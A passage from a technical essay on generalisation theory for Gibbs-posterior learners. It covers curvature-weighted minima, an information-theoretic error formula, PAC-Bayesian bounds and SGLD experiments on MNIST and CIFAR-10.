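The determinant weights enter when β goes to infinity. For the earlier minima with curvatures 1 and 100, tied after weight decay with 2λ = 1, the odds of about 7 to 1 give limiting shares of 88% and 12%. The average effective dimension is therefore 0.56, compared with 0.75 under equal shares. Kuzborskij and colleagues call the excess risk in this version a "pseudo" excess risk because this version draws the minimum at infinite β and then a point near it at finite β, which no actual learner does.

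The bound on the probability outside the ellipsoids contains a mistake in the February 2019 preprint. It has the form

1 − (a factor that tends to 1) · Σ_i exp(−βε_i(r)/3)

With two minima and a suitably shrinking r, both exponentials tend to 1, so the expression tends to 1 − 2 = −1, but a probability cannot be negative. The terms of the sum would need weights that add up to one. The probability does vanish under Hwang's conditions if r shrinks slowly enough, so the error affects the finite-β bound but not the limit.

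#### Low-rank minima

The preprint's formula for the limiting shares implies that low-rank minima, which have few positive Hessian eigenvalues, are more probable in the limit when the other eigenvalues are equal. Lowering one eigenvalue from h to 0 changes its factor in the determinant from h + 2λ to 2λ, so the weight rises by a factor of √((h + 2λ)/(2λ)). However, the preprint remarks that low-rank minima are less probable, which would mean less weight on the minima where the local bound is smallest.

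| Eigenvalues of H, with 2λ = 0.01 | Rank | Effective dimension | Determinant of H + 2λI | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0101 | 10 |
| 100 and 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.0121 | 9.2 |

The last two rows show that a low-rank minimum can be less probable if its remaining curvature is much greater. The remark therefore holds for some pairs of minima but not in general. It may have the same origin as the paper's confusing statement about ellipsoid volumes.

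### Generalisation error as information

The last term of the local bound, β/(2n), grows with β, although a real learner's generalisation error usually levels off. *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, by Gholamali Aminian, Yuheng Bu and colleagues, replaces such bounds with an exact formula:

average generalisation error = I_SKL(w; S) / β

S is the training set, and I_SKL is the symmetrised KL information, which measures how strongly w depends on S. It is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between two distributions over pairs (w, S). In the first, w is drawn from the posterior for S, and in the second, it is drawn from the posterior for an independent training set.

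The proof is short. The logarithm of the posterior density is

ln p(w | S) = ln prior(w) − βL(w, S) − ln Z(S)

I_SKL equals the average of this quantity over matched pairs minus its average over mismatched pairs. The first and last terms cancel because w has the same marginal distribution in both kinds of pair, and so does S. What remains is β times the difference between the average loss on an independent training set and the average loss on the learner's own, which is β times the generalisation error. The formula does not require a Hessian or assume that the examples are independent.

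The information also grows with β, so dividing by β does not make the error small at low temperature. Aminian and colleagues derive the error for a learner that estimates a mean under squared error. With 100 observations of variance 1 and a standard Gaussian prior, their formula gives a generalisation error of 0.010 at β = 0.5, 0.018 at β = 5 and 0.020 as β tends to infinity.

#### The limit for a single minimum

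If the loss has one nondegenerate minimum w*(S), the posterior approaches a Gaussian around it as β grows. Suppose its Hessian H is the same for every training set. The limiting generalisation error is then

tr(H · Cov(w*(S)))

where Cov(w*(S)) is the covariance matrix of the minimum across training sets. (If the Hessian varies with the data, there is an additional term.) To see why, treat the losses on two independent training sets as identical bowls with different centres. With one parameter, the bottom of the first bowl lies ½H times the squared distance between the centres above the bottom of the second. That squared distance averages twice the variance of w*, so the average difference is H times the variance.

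For log-loss and large n, the covariance of w* is approximately J⁻¹KJ⁻¹/n, where J is the Hessian of the population risk and K is the covariance of the gradients of single examples. The generalisation error is therefore tr(KJ⁻¹)/n. If the model is correctly specified, meaning that some parameter setting gives the true distribution, K = J and the error is d/n, which is the correction in the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models. Aminian and colleagues obtain the same value for the Bayesian posterior, where β = n.

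For a correctly specified model, the curvature cancels out of the generalisation error, so a smaller determinant makes a minimum more probable without reducing that error. In the urn example, the curvature is higher if a tenth of the tickets are white than if half are, but the estimated proportion varies less, by exactly enough to compensate. The generalisation error is about 1/n in both cases.

If the model is misspecified, a flatter minimum can generalise better or worse than a sharper one. Yang and Zhu's two Gaussian models, with curvatures of 0.25 and 2.59, have generalisation errors of 0.25/n and 2.59/n. The flatter one has the smaller error because its gradients are also much less noisy. If two minima with curvatures 1 and 100 both had a gradient variance of 1, their errors would be 1/n and 0.01/n, so the sharper minimum would generalise better.

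#### Several minima and the missing determinant

For M tied minima and a flat prior, Aminian and colleagues bound the generalisation error by the unweighted average of the M single-minimum values. They approximate the posterior by a mixture of Gaussians and introduce a label U for the component that w comes from. The pair (w, U) contains at least as much information about S as w alone. If U is independent of S, this information splits into a separate contribution from each minimum, which gives the average in the bound.

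The mixture in their appendix weights each Gaussian by the prior density at its centre and omits det(H)^(−1/2). A flat prior then gives every minimum a weight of 1/M, which is correct only if the determinants are equal. For curvatures of 1 and 100, the difference is large:

| Weights | Share of the flatter minimum | Average if its error is 0.01 and the sharper one's is 0.10 | Average if the errors are reversed |
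|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 50% | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Prior and determinant | 91% | 0.018 | 0.092 |

In the last column, the plain average is well below the average with the correct shares, so it cannot be trusted as an upper bound. Nobody has proved that the average with the correct shares (second row) is a bound either. The proof requires U to be independent of the training set, but the shares usually vary with the data because the Hessian determinants do.

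Exact ties are also rare, and at low temperature the learner picks whichever minimum happens to be deeper on the training set. This selection causes overfitting. In the earlier example, where n = 10,000 and the chance difference is about 0.01, choosing the lower training loss underestimates the expected loss by about 0.004 on average, the same amount that 40 extra parameters would add by the d/n formula. A label independent of the data cannot capture this effect.

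Symmetric copies of one minimum satisfy the assumptions, but all M values are then the same, so the bound adds nothing to the result for a single minimum.

### Bounds from the volume of low loss

Two papers from 2025 bound the risk at low temperature without a Hessian. Both use a PAC-Bayesian inequality for a single draw w from the posterior. For a loss between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draw:

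kl(L(w), R(w)) ≤ [ln(posterior density / prior density at w) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n

R(w) is the population risk, and kl(p, q) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. If the training loss is zero, the risk is at most the right-hand side.

The ratio of the densities is exp(−βL(w))/Z(β), so a lower bound on Z(β) is enough. Maurer obtains one by counting only parameter settings whose training loss is at most L(w) + r. Each contributes at least exp(−β(L(w) + r)), so the log ratio is at most

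βr + ln(1 / prior probability of a training loss of at most L(w) + r)

for any r, and the best r gives the tightest bound. Setting r = 1 reduces this to β, which gives a useful bound only when β is well below n. A smaller r can work at much larger β. In the MNIST-like example from earlier, with n = 10,000 and β = 100,000, r = 0.001 makes each of the two terms about 100. The bound is then roughly 200/10,000 = 0.02, the same order as the 1% test error.

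The low-loss volume covers the whole landscape, including regions far from w. If all the minima are isolated and nondegenerate, the volume at small r is proportional to the sum over the minima of prior(w_i) · det(H_i)^(−1/2). The determinants therefore affect the bound through this sum, which is the denominator of the determinant weights.

#### What this implies for one minimum

For a model with one parameter, a uniform prior on an interval of length 2, and two minima of zero loss with curvatures 1 and 100, the bound on the risk is 0.012 when β = 10,000, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The bound is the same whether the draw w lands at the flatter minimum or the sharper one, because it depends on w only through its training loss. If the sharper minimum were the only one, the bound would be 0.015.

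A flat minimum elsewhere improves the guarantee for a draw from the sharp one because the guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the random choice of minimum. If the sharper minimum is drawn with probability 1/11 on every training set, an overall failure rate of 5% allows a failure rate of up to 55% among the draws that land there. Maurer presents the result as support for the belief that flat minima generalise well. The result shows that a large total volume of low loss is good for a Gibbs learner, but it does not prove that the flatter of two minima has the lower test error on a given training set.

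The bound has a finite limit as β grows if the parameter settings with the lowest loss have positive prior probability p. This can happen when the loss counts classification errors, since small changes to the parameters may leave every prediction unchanged. The log ratio then never exceeds ln(1/p). With a million equally likely settings, of which 1,000 fit the data perfectly, the log ratio is at most ln(1,000), or 6.9, for every β. Isolated minima have zero prior probability, and for them the log ratio grows as (d/2) ln β.

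Maurer also proves that the low-loss volume on a training set is close to the low-loss volume for the population risk, apart from a small shift in the loss. With random labels, no setting has a low population risk, so the volume of settings that fit the training set must be tiny, even if training finds some of them. The bound is hard to use mainly because nobody can measure a probability like 10^(−44) by drawing settings from the prior, and Maurer says the bound seems incomputable.

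### Bounds from losses at higher temperatures

Maurer and colleagues avoid measuring the volume by integrating the average training loss over inverse temperature. The derivative of −ln Z(β) is the average training loss at β, so −ln Z(β) is the integral of that average from 0 to β. If a draw at β has zero training loss, the log ratio in the PAC-Bayesian inequality equals this integral, which is the area under the curve of average loss against inverse temperature. The area is small, and the bound good, when the average loss falls quickly while β is small.

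The area also depends on the curvature of the loss. If the loss is ½hw², which has curvature h, and the prior is a standard Gaussian, then the average loss at γ is ½h/(1 + γh), and the area under it from γ = 0 to β is ½ ln(1 + βh). This loss is unbounded, so the example illustrates only the area.

| Curvature h | Average loss at β = 1 | Average loss at β = 1,000 | Area up to β = 1 | Area up to β = 1,000 |
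|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.35 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 2.31 | 5.76 |

At β = 1,000 the average losses are nearly equal, so the curvature cannot be inferred from low-temperature training losses. The areas differ by 2.3 nats, which is ½ ln(100), and 85% of that difference comes from β below 1. When a landscape has many minima, the area depends on all of them, so this bound does not rank individual minima either.

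Langevin learners approach the posterior only gradually. For a process that starts at the prior and leaves the Gibbs posterior unchanged, let q be the fraction of the initial KL divergence from the posterior that remains. Maurer and colleagues prove that the learner's KL divergence from the prior is at most

q · β · (average loss under the prior) + (1 − q) · (area under the curve)

With β = 10,000, an average loss of 0.5 under the prior and an area of 500, this limit falls from 5,000 nats at the start to 950 when q = 0.1. Slow mixing therefore weakens the guarantee but does not invalidate it. SGLD has a slightly different long-run distribution, which adds error terms.

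#### Experiments

Maurer and colleagues trained ReLU networks with SGLD on 8,000 images, at nine values of β from 0 to 64,000. The MNIST task was to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the CIFAR-10 task was to separate animals from vehicles. They also trained each network on random labels. For the networks with two hidden layers, the training error on random labels fell to about 10% or less at β = 64,000, while the bound on the test error stayed above 50%, as it should. With true labels, the training error on MNIST had already fallen from 50% to 17% by β = 500.

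| Task and network | Calibration factor | Bound at β = 1,000 | Bound at β = 64,000 | Test error at β = 64,000 | Test error with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 17.7% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 23.5% | 13.1% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.08 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 29.1% | 22.7% | 17.2% | 14.2% |
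| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 36.4% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.18 | 23.3% | 20.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |

All the bounds are above the test errors. On both tasks, the bounds at β = 1,000 rank the three networks in the same order as their test errors at β = 64,000. This supports the idea that high-temperature losses predict low-temperature generalisation, though three networks per task is a small sample. The comparisons are between networks and between kinds of labels, so they do not test whether a network's flatter minima generalise better.

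The calibration factor is the weak point. A rigorous bound would have to include the error of the SGLD approximation, which would require step sizes of about 10^(−7) even under generous assumptions, while the experiments used 0.01 and 0.005. Maurer and colleagues instead multiply the measured area by the smallest factor that brings the bound for random labels up to 50%, the known true error. They assume that the approximation distorts the areas for true and random labels in the same proportion. The factor was stable over ten random seeds, at 0.75 ± 0.02 for MNIST and 0.84 ± 0.02 for CIFAR-10.

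The factor may still be wrong even though it is stable. With 8,000 random labels and zero training error, the PAC-Bayesian inequality requires a log ratio of at least about 5,500 nats. The true value could be much higher, but the calibration assumes it equals this minimum. All the factors in the table are below one, so calibration always lowers the bound, and for LeNet-5 it shrinks the area more than twelvefold. The calibrated numbers are therefore estimates with no guarantee, although they held up in these tests.

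On the full ten-digit MNIST task, the bounds were 24.7% for a fully connected network and 20.3% for a convolutional one, with test errors of 3.4% and 1.8%. The best comparable bounds from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who trained networks specifically to obtain good guarantees, were 31.6% and 21.7%.
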